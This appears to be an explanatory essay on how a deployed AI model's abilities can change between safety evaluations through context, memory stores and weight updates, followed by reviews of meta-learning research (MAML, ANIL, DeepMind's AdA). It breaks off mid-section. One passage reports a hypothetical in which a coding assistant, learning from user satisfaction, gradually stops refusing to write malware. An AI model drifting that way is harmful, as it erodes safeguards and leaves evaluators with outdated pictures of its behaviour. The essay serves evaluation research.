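# How Fast a Deployed AI Model's Abilities Can Change Between Evaluations

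## How a deployed model's abilities can change between evaluations

Before a company releases a large AI model, its own staff and sometimes outside testers evaluate it on programming problems, mathematics, long tasks with tools, and attempts to extract dangerous help. The results describe the version they tested. For large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, this used to be close enough, because a released model stayed the same until the company replaced it. Many products now change after release. Some keep notes from one conversation to the next, and at least one company retrains models on what its users did earlier the same day. Before the next evaluation, a score from release day can therefore describe a system that nobody uses any more.

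*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, under two arrangements. In the usual one, the developer trains CodeBot, freezes its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output), tests it and releases it. Months later the developer produces a version 2 and tests that too. In the alternative, the weights are never frozen, and they shift a little each time a user accepts a suggestion, rejects one or types a correction. If the developer tested this CodeBot in January, by June it would be running on weights that nobody had tested.

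The January 2026 essay treats the version without a freeze as some way off for the largest models. It also doesn't count stored notes or document lookup as continual learning (learning from a stream of experience after release, while keeping earlier abilities), because an operator can delete a bad document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad pattern from the weights. That distinction is reasonable if the concern is fixing problems, but it seems wrong for judging how long a test score stays valid. If the assistant solves more of a user's tasks in June than it did in January, the January score is out of date, whether the change is in the weights or in a text file.

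### Context, store and weights

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider definition. Its baseline is a frozen system, where every request is independent and the same question has the same spread of possible answers for every user on every day. The paper distinguishes three levels of continual learning by what carries the adaptation.

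At the lowest level, a model's abilities can change through its context window, the text available to it while it answers. Within one session, a coding assistant can read a project's files, run the tests, get an error message and write a better patch on the second try. Researchers call this in-context learning. The improvement comes from material in the model's input, leaves the weights unchanged and is lost when the session ends.

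A deployed system can also write to an external store and read from it in later sessions. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has such a store. In an example from GitHub (2026), a Copilot agent reviewing code notices that a version number must match in three files. It calls a tool that saves a short record with this fact, the reason for keeping it, and the files and line numbers that support it. The next session on that repository (where the project's code is stored) starts with the most recent records in the prompt. The prompt also includes instructions to check the cited lines before relying on a record, and to save a corrected one if the code no longer matches it.

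Giving a coding agent memory doesn't change the model's weights, but it can change how often developers accept the agent's work. In a GitHub A/B test, memory raised the share of the agent's pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that developers merged by seven percentage points, from 83% to 90%. GitHub measured this itself, and a merge rate is a looser measure than a score on a fixed set of problems because it records what developers accepted. But the result does come from real work.

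At the top level, the model's weights change after release in response to experience. Pacchiardi and colleagues also include changes to an agent's architecture at this level. They exclude new versions from the provider and one-off fine-tuning by a user (a short extra round of training on chosen examples), because both require a deliberate act. Cursor, which retrains coding models on user feedback every few hours, is hard to classify because each update is formally a new version, but to users the frequent updates look much like continual learning.

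The three levels fit into one expression. Pacchiardi and colleagues write a system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$ as $z_{s,t}$, which includes whatever the system carries forward, such as earlier messages, stored notes or altered weights. The system samples its response to a request $x$ from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system the state is always $z_{0,0}$, so the distribution depends only on the request. A tester in January samples from $p(\cdot \mid z_{0,0}, x)$. A user after turn 3 of session 40 samples from $p(\cdot \mid z_{40,3}, x)$, and how much the two distributions differ is an empirical question.

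The channel through which a model is changed does not determine how long the change lasts. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of modifying a trained model and treats persistence as its own dimension. Some methods alter the weights for a single answer and then restore them, while others leave the weights alone but keep a prompt or a document collection in production from one version to the next. The paper therefore recommends documenting the persistence of the model's parameters separately from the persistence of the system. Copilot's memory, for example, does not change the weights, so an evaluator learns rather little from knowing that the weights have not changed.

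### Snapshot, interval and cycle

The deployed system is the released model with its tools, memory and surrounding software. The harness is the part of that software that gives the model its tools, manages its context and runs it on tasks. A snapshot is the fixed version of a system that evaluators test. For the coding assistant, the snapshot is the January weights in the January harness, probably with an empty memory store. The evaluation interval is the time between two scheduled evaluations of the same deployed system, here about 180 days.

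The adaptation cycle is the time from new experience to changed behaviour. It can be as short as one turn when the model adapts through its context. If the model adapts through a store like Copilot's, the cycle lasts until the next session that reads the new record. If it adapts through its weights, the cycle lasts as long as the developer needs to collect feedback, train the model, check the result and release it.

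Update access describes who or what can change a system's context, stored memory or weights after release, and how often. Developers also have this access, and they use it for reasons unrelated to learning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes user complaints in March and April 2026 that Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that deleted earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short, which was live for four days. The underlying model service was unaffected, so anyone testing the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface would have missed all three changes.

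The last term, task distribution, means the range of tasks that a model meets in training or deployment and how often each occurs. The testers in January may have used small public Python puzzles, while a bank's programmers may work mostly on forty-year-old payment code. The assistant can get much better at the bank's work without its puzzle score changing, and its puzzle score can rise without it getting better at the bank's work.

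These terms help separate three quantities that people often confuse: how often a system updates, how much its abilities change, and how much better the next model is. A system can update every few hours without improving. A large improvement from CodeBot 1 to CodeBot 2 also doesn't show how much CodeBot 1's abilities changed while it was on sale.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose the assistant solves 30% of a set of tasks in January and 40% in July. It may have had the ability in January, but the testers failed to bring it out. Evaluators try to get a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools or more time to reason, which is called elicitation. If January's testers could have reached 40% with the same snapshot and a better prompt, then their test was weak and the system's ability has not grown. The reverse happened when Anthropic lowered a default setting in Claude Code,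 and measured performance fell although the ability remained. Anthropic moved the setting from high to medium on March 4 and back on April 7. In between, any user could restore the old behaviour with a command, though most kept the default.

The assistant may instead have learned to do something that no prompt would have got out of the January snapshot. This threatens evaluations most directly, though in practice there is no sharp line between it and elicitation. Copilot's record about the version number is new information, but it is useful in only one repository. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish such factual knowledge from capabilities, which apply across many tasks. An evaluator can make the same distinction by testing on repositories that the store has no records about.

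Abilities also disappear. A model can lose an earlier ability because it learned something new, which is called forgetting. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to ample evidence of this when developers fine-tune a model on one domain. Performance also degrades as a context grows very long. Bugs can also remove abilities. The Claude Code bug was in a change meant to clear old reasoning once, in sessions idle for more than an hour. The change instead cleared it on every later turn, so the model kept editing code without the record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users saw forgetfulness and repetition until the fix 15 days later.

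The last kind of change is in a model's willingness to do a task. In a scenario from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay, CodeBot refuses to write malware in January. Thousands of users then object to its refusals, most of them honest security professionals or developers trying to do their work. Because the system learns from user satisfaction, it refuses less and less. The essay gives no measurements of this effect. The cases that follow are mainly about ability, but willingness also affects test scores. Most capability tests count a refusal as a failure, so a system that only stops refusing will appear to have gained an ability.

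### A simple model of the gap

A toy calculation with invented numbers can illustrate what determines how much a score could change in six months.

Let $a(n)$ be the system's score after $n$ adaptation cycles. Let $c$ be its adaptation ceiling, the best score that the update process can reach on the task however many cycles it runs. Suppose each cycle closes a fixed fraction $k$ of the remaining distance to the ceiling. After one cycle the distance is $(1-k)$ times what it was, after two cycles $(1-k)^2$ times, and so on, which gives

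$$a(n) = c - (c - a(0))(1-k)^n$$

Suppose a system's score starts at 30%, with a ceiling of 60% and $k$ = 1%. If the developer updates the system monthly, it goes through six cycles between the January and July tests, and its score rises to about 32%. Few evaluators would worry about that. If a cycle takes five hours, the system completes thirty cycles in just over six days, and its score rises to about 38%. After 180 days it has completed 864 cycles, and its score has effectively reached the ceiling. The table adds two cycle lengths and shows the effect of doubling the speed or raising the ceiling.

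| Length of cycle | Full cycles in 180 days | Final score, k = 1%, c = 60% | Final score, k = 2%, c = 60% | Final score, k = 1%, c = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 6 | 31.8% | 33.4% | 32.9% |
| One week | 25 | 36.7% | 41.9% | 41.1% |
| One day | 180 | 55.1% | 59.2% | 71.8% |
| Five hours | 864 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

With monthly or weekly cycles, doubling the speed does slightly more than raising the ceiling by twenty points. With daily cycles, raising the ceiling does more, and with five-hour cycles, doubling the speed makes no visible difference. This depends on the product $nk$. When it is well below 1, the gain is roughly $nk(c - a(0))$, so speed and headroom matter equally. When it is well above 1, the system nearly reaches its ceiling before the next evaluation. So when cycles are short relative to the evaluation interval, an evaluator should care more about the ceiling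 than about how fast the system approaches it.

That argument assumes that $k$ is the same for every cycle length, but five hours of use yield much less feedback than a month of use, so each short cycle would probably achieve less. Updating more often helps only if it makes the system learn more per month. If the system learns only as much per month as it did with monthly updates, $k$ for a five-hour cycle drops to about 0.007%, and the score in July is 31.8% again.

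The model also leaves out forgetting, so the score can never fall. It treats all feedback as correct, but users sometimes accept wrong suggestions and reject right ones, so some cycles will make the system worse. Its ceiling is fixed, although a new tool could raise it and a change in the users' work could lower it.

Measurements on real systems suggest that these omissions are serious. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave AI systems sequences of related tasks in six domains and compared each system with a copy of itself that started every task afresh. They report the gain as a share of the available headroom:

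$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\,sf} - \bar{r}^{\,sl}}{r_{max} - \bar{r}^{\,sl}}$$

Here $\bar{r}^{\,sf}$ is the average score with accumulated experience, $\bar{r}^{\,sl}$ the average without it, and $r_{max}$ the highest score possible on the task. The best system captured 25.4%. On a task with a maximum of 100%, that would lift an assistant from 30% to an average of about 48%. (The denominator is the distance to a perfect score. The toy model's $c$ is the best that one particular update process can manage, which may be far lower.)

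The best system was also the simplest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context. When the same model kept a notepad instead, its gain was 18.2%. GPT-5.4 fell from 20.1% with full history to 7.8% with a notepad. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. This slightly overstates their results, since GPT-5.4 did as well with the memory product Mem0 as with full history, at the same cost. They observed that stored state often hurt because systems settled on wrong beliefs early and kept them despite feedback. In one task, the researchers reorganised a database halfway through, which made some of the systems' notes false.

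### What update access has to provide

A deployed model's abilities can change between evaluations only if the system and the people who run it meet several conditions. The first group concerns update access.

- Something must be writable after release, by someone or something that actually writes to it. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory*, Copilot creates facts about a repository only in response to actions by people who may change its code and who have the feature switched on.
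- There must be a usable feedback signal. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual reinforcement learning (training by reward) in deployed systems, starts its checklist for designers with this: does the system go on receiving evaluative signals after release? Coding is a favourable case, with failing tests and rejected patches in abundance. Advice whose quality shows only years later is an unfavourable one.
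- The change must persist long enough to accumulate. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) gives records a life of 28 days. Since an agent can save a useful record again and so renew its date, this limits stale records more than it limits learning.
- It makes a large difference whether users share what the system learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that stores and weight updates can be separate for each user or feed one central system. If they are central, everyone's assistant moves at once and one new test could cover it. If they are separate, there are soon thousands of different assistants, each learning only from its own user's experience.
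- The change must get through whatever release checks exist. Anthropic tested the instruction about short answers for several weeks and found no regression. A broader set of evaluations, run after the complaints, included one on which the instruction cost 3%.

In that last case, a developer made a deliberate edit and had time to test it. A record that an agent saves in the middle of a session doesn't get that testing, although agents may check it in another way. GitHub planted false records in test repositories and reports that the agents caught the contradictions in every case. Those records were easy to verify because they cited particular lines of code. A belief about how an opponent plays poker (another of the tasks in *Continual Learning Bench*) is harder to verify because it has no such citation.

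### What the task distribution has to provide

Update access helps only if experience with one task helps with the next. New tasks have to resemble earlier ones, or the tasks that training prepared the system for, in a way the system can use. Asawa and colleagues admitted tasks to their benchmark only if they shared hidden structure, and they note that combining items from ordinary benchmarks doesn't provide this, because those items are chosen to be independent. Workplace tasks need shared structure too. An assistant that works in one codebase for six months sees the same naming habits every day, but one that answers unrelated questions from strangers may find no repeated patterns to learn from.

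Gains on one task may also fail to carry over to a similar one. Asawa and colleagues separated gains within one variant of a task from gains carried over to the next variant. Some systems, including GPT-5.4 with full history, were adapting to what they had just seen and carried over almost no gains.

A system also needs enough examples to learn from, and the number needed varies widely. In the benchmark's sales forecasting task, the best system's scores had risen by the third problem. In the radio monitoring task, the same system had to work out which channels were in use from a series of 90 scans, with transmitters that fell silent for long stretches. Its advantage there grew gradually. Both sequences are short compared with six months of daily use, so they don't set an upper limit on what a deployed system could learn.

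Finally, the system needs the abilities that learning requires. An assistant that cannot understand error messages will not learn from them, however many it sees. The clearest example in *Continual Learning Bench* is a set of epidemiological studies full of confounding variables (factors that make two things look causally related when they are not). Domain experts judged that the underlying pattern could be learned from the data, but none of the evaluated systems found it. The best system's scores stayed close to zero with or without experience.

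## Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) and the need for similar tasks

The need for familiar tasks is easiest to see in small networks that researchers trained specifically to learn fast. Meta-learning means training a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data or in few steps. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced MAML, which became the best-known method, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It works with any model that can be trained by gradient descent, which calculates how the error would change with each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. MAML only searches for good starting weights, without adding any parts to the network.

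These networks were tiny by current standards and their scores are outdated, but the researchers knew exactly which tasks each network had trained on. That is hard to establish for a language model trained on much of the internet.

### How MAML works

In a 5-way, 1-shot task, a network must tell five classes of image apart after seeing one labelled example of each. Each new set of five classes is a separate task. Training repeats four steps.

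1. Sample a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. For each task, copy the shared starting weights $\theta$ and take one or a few gradient steps on a handful of labelled examples. This is the inner loop, which learns a single task.
3. Score each adapted copy on other examples from the same task.
4. Adjust $\theta$ so that those scores would have been better, and throw the copies away. This is the outer loop, the training across many tasks that makes the inner loop fast.

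With a single inner step of size $\alpha$, the outer loop is trying to solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the error on task $i$. The gradient inside the brackets comes from the handful of examples, and the error outside them from the held-out ones. Ordinary pretraining on the same tasks would minimise $\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$, the error before any adaptation. MAML minimises the error afterwards, so the starting weights can be useless for every individual task as long as each task is a short step away.

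The outer loop must compute how a change in $\theta$ alters the result of the inner step, which involves a gradient of a gradient. Finn and colleagues found they could drop this second-order part with almost no loss of accuracy. On one image test, accuracy went from 48.7% to 48.1%, well within the margin of error, and the network computations ran about a third faster.

After training, the outer loop stops. The model adapts to each new task using only the inner loop, starting from $\theta$ each time, so what it learns on one task doesn't carry over to the next. A coding assistant that worked this way would adapt within seconds but, given the same examples, would be no better in June than in January. Its abilities would drift only if someone kept the adapted weights or continued running the outer loop after release.

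### Sine waves and photographs

Finn and colleagues first tested MAML on sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own amplitude (between 0.1 and 5) and phase, and the network had to predict the wave's height at any point between −5 and 5. In training, it took one inner step on ten points. When the network was then given five points from a new wave, it had a mean squared error of 0.67 after one step, 0.38 after five and 0.35 after ten.

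For comparison, they pretrained a network on the same range of waves in the ordinary way and let it take gradient steps on the five points. Its errors were 2.41, 2.23 and 2.19. A flat line at zero would score about 4.25 on these waves. Ordinary pretraining did badly because different waves require different outputs for the same input, so the network learned to predict their average. The MAML network had learned that waves repeat, and it could infer a wave's shape in one half of the range even when all its points came from the other half.

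The image tests used Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and MiniImagenet, which contains photographs of everyday objects and animals. The classes in the test tasks never appeared in training. On 5-way Omniglot tasks, MAML was right 98.7% of the time with one example per class and 99.9% with five. On MiniImagenet, its accuracy was 48.7% with one example and 63.1% with five, where guessing gives 20%. Finn and colleagues compared the MiniImagenet results with published figures for ordinary fine-tuning, which were 28.9% and 49.8%.

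That comparison overstated MAML's advantage. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) reran several methods under common conditions and gave the fine-tuning baseline the usual data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images). With five examples per class, the baseline then reached 62.5%, against 62.7% for their version of MAML, reducing MAML's lead from thirteen points to 0.2. With one example per class, MAML still led by about four points.

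### A toy case with one weight

A model with a single weight shows what distance from the training tasks does to fast learning. Let task $t$ have the loss $(\theta - t)^2/2$, so that $t$ is the ideal weight for that task. The gradient is $\theta - t$, and a step of size 0.5 halves the distance to $t$. After $m$ steps from a starting weight $\theta_0$,

$$|\theta_m - t| = |\theta_0 - t| \times 0.5^m$$

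Suppose the training tasks are centred on 0. The average loss after adaptation is lowest when $\theta_0$ is the average of the training tasks, so MAML starts from 0. A new task with $t = 1$ is similar to the training tasks, and after five steps its error is 1/32, or about 0.03. A task with $t = 10$ is much less similar, and after five steps its error is 10/32, or about 0.31. Both errors have fallen by the same proportion, but the second is still ten times as large, and the less similar task needs four more steps to do as well as the first.

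The learner needs only four extra steps because the toy example leaves out most of what is difficult. It gives the learner the exact gradient, whereas a real learner has a few noisy examples. If a real learner estimates $t$ from $K$ measurements with noise $\sigma$, its estimate is typically off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, however many steps it takes.

The toy example also gives every task an equally steep loss. If a task's loss were $c(\theta - t)^2/2$, each step would multiply the distance by $1 - 0.5c$. With $c = 0.1$, a task at distance 1 would still have an error of 0.77 after five steps. With $c = 5$, each step would overshoot by more than the last, and the error would grow to 7.6. So a task can be close to the training tasks and still be hard to learn with the step size that worked for those tasks.

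A bigger problem with the toy example is that its single weight can reach any value of $t$. A real network may lack the features that a distant task requires, and a few more steps on five examples will rarely create them. The toy example also doesn't show MAML's advantage over ordinary pretraining, because both would start from the average, which was a poor starting point in the sine-wave test.

### What the theory promises

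A theorem supports the hope that practice on some tasks will help with others. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) describes a learner in an environment of related tasks, represented as a probability distribution $Q$ over tasks. In a face-recognition environment, for instance, nearly all the probability falls on tasks of the form "tell this person from everyone else". The learner draws $n$ tasks from $Q$, with $m$ examples of each, and uses them to choose a hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$, the set of solutions it will consider for later tasks. In a neural network, this can mean fixing the features and leaving only the output weights to be learned.

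Baxter measures a hypothesis space by the best error it allows on each task, averaged over the environment:

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim Q}\Big[\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathrm{er}_P(h)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is a task, $h$ is one candidate solution and $\mathrm{er}_P(h)$ is its error on that task. By the theorem, if $n$ and $m$ are large enough, then with high probability this average is at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ above the average error measured on the training tasks. For a network with $W$ feature weights and $k$ features, the number of training tasks that is enough to guarantee this grows roughly in proportion to $W$. Once the features are learned, a new task from the same environment needs only about $k$ examples, because only the output weights remain to be estimated. As in MAML, slow learning across many tasks is followed by fast learning on each new one.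 Baxter also cites a similar experiment, in which a measure of similarity learned from 400 Japanese characters helped a system learn 2,600 others.

The guarantee covers only the average across tasks, so Baxter points out that it doesn't rule out very bad performance on some tasks, though it limits how common such tasks can be. If the average error is at most 5%, at most a tenth of the tasks drawn from $Q$ can have a best error of 50% or more.

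The theorem covers only tasks drawn from the environment $Q$. A task that has no probability under $Q$ contributes nothing to the average error, so a hypothesis space could fail on it completely without contradicting the theorem. Suppose a system's users bring tasks from a different distribution, but no kind of task is more than three times as common as it was in $Q$. Then the average error can at most triple, for example from 5% to 15%. If users bring a kind of task that $Q$ never produced, the theorem puts no limit on the error. The system may still perform adequately, but someone has to test it to find out. The theorem is also about the best solution in the space, which a few gradient steps may not find.

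### Rapid learning or feature reuse

MAML's speed has two possible explanations. The outer loop might find weights from which a few steps produce large, useful changes throughout the network (rapid learning). Or it might find features that already suit the new tasks, so little except the final layer has to change (feature reuse).

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, trained networks with MAML on MiniImagenet. Freezing every layer except the last at test time lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 61.0% with five examples per class, and from 46.9% to 46.3% with one. They also compared each layer's output before and after the network adapted to a new task, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The earlier layers scored above 0.9 and the final layer below 0.5.

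The researchers then tested a simpler version called ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), in which only the final layer adapts, both in training and afterwards. It scored 61.5% and ran about four times faster in use than MAML. They also tried removing the final layer at test time. The network computed features for the labelled examples and the new image, then chose an answer by giving the most weight to the labels of the most similar examples. This method was 62.2% accurate without changing any weights for the new task.

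Nearly all of the network's performance therefore came from the outer loop's training. With the same method of comparing features, a network with random weights scored 43.2%. A network trained on all the tasks at once, with no task-specific final layer, did even worse, at 34.2%. So the outer loop's way of training was valuable, even though its stated purpose, preparing the whole network to change quickly, was mostly unnecessary on these tests.

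Raghu and colleagues note that they mainly used standard benchmarks such as Omniglot and MiniImagenet. In both, the test classes are new but come from the same collection as the training classes. Features learned from the training classes ought to be good enough for such similar test classes, so the result may be due as much to the benchmarks as to MAML.

### Tests on less familiar images

Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Dataset*, object that the usual benchmarks only measure generalisation within one dataset. They built a benchmark from ten image collections and kept two, traffic signs and the MSCOCO photographs, out of training. The number of classes and examples also varies from task to task. Later researchers added three more collections, and *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) trains on eight of the thirteen and holds out five.

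On this benchmark, Triantafillou and colleagues started MAML's final layer from zero in each task because the number of classes varies. When they made a small change and started it from the average features of each class's examples, the new version beat plain first-order MAML by a large margin. The result of a few training steps therefore depends heavily on where the final layer starts, even with good features.

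Chen and colleagues ran a simpler test of unfamiliar tasks. They trained networks on MiniImagenet and tested them on distinguishing bird species, given five examples of each. This is a considerable shift because, according to *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019), MiniImagenet's usual 64 training classes include only three types of bird, none of them among the 200 in the bird collection. The table compares the results of these networks with those of networks trained on other birds. ProtoNet is a meta-learning method that assigns an image to the class with the nearest average features.

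| Method | Accuracy after training on birds | Accuracy after training on MiniImagenet | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then a new final layer | 82.9% | 65.6% | 17.3 |
| ProtoNet | 86.6% | 62.0% | 24.6 |
| MAML | 83.5% | 51.3% | 32.1 |

When the networks had trained on birds, MAML matched ordinary training. After the shift, it was fourteen points behind, and ordinary training beat all four meta-learning methods in the study. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the meta-learners having practised only on tasks from a single dataset, so they hadn't learned to adapt to anything very different. MAML's accuracy improved markedly, especially on the birds, when it took 100 steps on the new examples instead of a few, so at least some of the loss came from stopping too early.

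Meta-learning does not always lose when the tasks change, despite the bird result. Chen and colleagues also trained on Omniglot without its Latin characters and tested on digits and English letters from another collection. With one example per class, MAML scored 72.0% and ordinary training 63.9%. With five, the gap was only about two points. They attribute the difference to overfitting, since they hadn't used data augmentation in this experiment.

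Evidence also suggests that feature reuse stops being enough as tasks become less familiar. *Meta-ticket* (2022) discusses BOIL, a variant of MAML whose inner loop changes the earlier layers and leaves the last one fixed, the reverse of ANIL. In tests on datasets other than the one used for training, BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL.

### Large gains from existing abilities

If a few gradient steps barely change a network's features, those steps can only put existing features to a new use. For example, a network that already responds differently to fur and feathers uses five photographs to learn which output stands for which animal. In this sense, the inner loop mostly redirects abilities that the outer loop created.

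The gain on a particular task can still be very large. In a 5-way task, classes are assigned to outputs arbitrarily, so before adaptation the network can't do better on average than guessing, which gives 20% accuracy. In Raghu and colleagues' experiment, adapting only the last layer raised accuracy to 61%, a gain of 41 points without any new features.

Finn and colleagues also trained a controller for a simulated two-dimensional "cheetah" robot that had to run forwards in some tasks and backwards in others. Its average reward was −51 before adaptation and 293 after one gradient step. Raghu and colleagues later found that adapting only the final layer was enough for this task, and in their experiments doing so gave more than twice the reward of full MAML. The controller had presumably already learned to run, and adaptation only had to set the direction.

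How much of such a gain a tester sees depends on elicitation. A tester who gives the January snapshot no examples will record 20%, and one who gives it five per class and runs the inner loop will record about 61%. If later adaptation works by redirecting existing abilities, the second tester can measure much of it on release day, provided the examples resemble the tasks users will bring. That test will miss changes that depend on new features, which take longer training to build. These were also small networks with narrow training. A large language model has features for far more kinds of task, so redirection can probably change its abilities more.

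Language models rarely need MAML to adapt to a new task, because they can now often do so through in-context learning, from a few worked examples in the prompt. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, observe that as models grow, they increasingly show behaviour that once required special training schemes, though without precise definitions and measures it is hard to tell how much of this is genuine meta-learning. Afdideh and colleagues' taxonomy includes techniques that remain available after a more general method has displaced them, and gradient-based meta-learning in language models appears to be one. In-context learning also lets anyone who can write a prompt adapt the model, whereas running MAML's inner loop requires permission to change the weights.

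## DeepMind's Adaptive Agent and learning within a session

Unlike MAML, in-context learning does not change a network's weights for each new task. Training can store a learning procedure in the weights of a network with memory. The network then runs that procedure on each new task and stores what it learns in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes its input.

Suppose an agent gets four attempts at a task in which one of four pairs of objects gives a reward. After training on many such tasks, the agent will probably try a new pair after a failure and repeat a pair that worked. This rule is stored in its weights, while the record of which pairs have failed is in its activations. With this rule, its chance of success is 25% on the first attempt, then 50%, 75% and 100% on the next three. Clearing its memory after every attempt would keep the chance at 25%.

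In symbols, a simple version of such an agent updates its memory $h$ and chooses its action $a$ at each step $t$ by

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes and $r$ is the reward it received. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$. After training, only $h$ changes.

Hoppmann and Scholz call such systems memory-based meta-learners and trace them to RL², a method that appeared at about the same time as MAML. The outer loop is reinforcement learning across many tasks. The inner loop develops without being programmed, because an agent that uses its early attempts to learn about a task earns more reward in later attempts.

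### The Adaptive Agent's world

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, was a large-scale attempt to train an agent that learns within a session. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained it in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that the agent sees in first person, as pixels. Each task combines a landscape, some objects, a goal and a set of "production rules". One such rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The designers could hide a whole rule, or only one of its objects or its condition, so that the agent had to experiment. XLand 2.0 allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks.

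Each attempt at a task, which Bauer and colleagues call a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then returns to its starting state, but the agent keeps its memory. In training, AdA got one to six trials at a task before the episode ended and its memory was cleared. The memory is a Transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, which can retrieve relevant activations from those it has stored. In the main experiment, the memory covered 1,800 time steps, enough for six of the longest trials.

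Most randomly chosen tasks were too hard or too easy for AdA to learn from, so Bauer and colleagues tried two ways of selecting them. One compared AdA's score on each candidate task with that of an agent that did nothing, and kept the task only if AdA seemed likely to learn from it. The other kept an archive of the tasks with the largest estimated regret, the gap between the reward AdA got and the reward it could have got. This method measured regret only on the last trial, which favours tasks that AdA still hadn't mastered after several attempts. Both methods strongly outperformed random selection, and the regret method did better of the two, especially when AdA had many trials. The selected tasks also became more complex as training went on, although neither method selected for complexity.

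### Gains over repeated attempts

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same distribution as its training tasks, none of which it had trained on. Extra trials improved its score on more than 80% of them. The largest gain came between one trial and two, but AdA kept improving up to thirteen trials, about twice as many as it had in training. Its score on the first trial still matched that of an agent trained only on single trials.

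On a typical task, AdA tried combinations of objects until one worked, then used its remaining trials to do the same thing faster. In one task, after eight trials, it performed nearly as well as a copy that the researchers had fine-tuned on the test tasks. So a few minutes of learning in activations can sometimes improve performance nearly as much as further training of the weights.

Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also rescaled each group's results by its own best score. The comparison is fair evidence that AdA needed about as many attempts as people did. But AdA had already practiced for 100 billion steps in XLand, so "human timescale" describes only the last few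 minutes of its learning.

AdA's failures are consistent with MAML's results on unfamiliar images. People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, which requires using one object to move another, but AdA couldn't. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Bauer and colleagues also showed AdA demonstrations before it played. Demonstrations by a fine-tuned agent improved its scores, though not to the demonstrator's level, and those by people couldn't make up for gaps in the tasks AdA had trained on.

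### Effects of memory, size and task variety

Bauer and colleagues retrained AdA, changing one factor at a time, to find out what its learning depended on. They trained once per setting because they had seen little variation between runs.

Memory had the most visible effect on adaptation. A recurrent network, which compresses all its past inputs into one running state, failed to adapt. Adding an attention mechanism, which gives the network access to stored activations, recovered most of the Transformer's performance. Longer memories also helped, even when shorter ones already covered the whole episode.

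Larger networks also did better, and their advantage grew with the number of trials. The researchers tested Transformers with 6 million to 265 million parameters. The largest did well only when it began its training by imitating a smaller, already trained agent. Without that start, it did much worse than a network with 23 million parameters.

To test the effect of task variety, DeepMind compared training on a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 landscapes and 50,000 games) with training on a pool of 25 billion. AdA scored higher with the larger pool, most clearly on the tasks it found hardest, and the larger network gained more. Added variety therefore still helped beyond 200 million tasks, though many of those tasks shared a landscape or a set of rules.

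AdA's training suggests that a bigger context window does not necessarily produce more learning. When AdA was trained on at most six trials, it stopped improving after about thirteen, even with a longer memory. Training it on up to 24 trials let it improve for longer, and with both changes it could keep adapting for more than half an hour.

### How many training tasks are enough

XLand is too complicated for anyone to work out what the best possible learner would do. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem where this is possible. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{w}$. The network sees up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and an output

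$$y = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + \text{noise}$$

and has to predict the output for new inputs. The researchers trained small Transformers on a fixed set of $M$ such tasks, drawn from a bell curve, and then tested them on new tasks drawn from the same curve.

A network could solve the training tasks in two ways. It could memorise the $M$ lists and use the examples to work out which one applied. This is the best strategy for the training tasks but fails on new ones. Or it could learn ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates $\mathbf{w}$ from the examples while pulling the estimate slightly towards zero. This is the best strategy for new tasks drawn from the bell curve.

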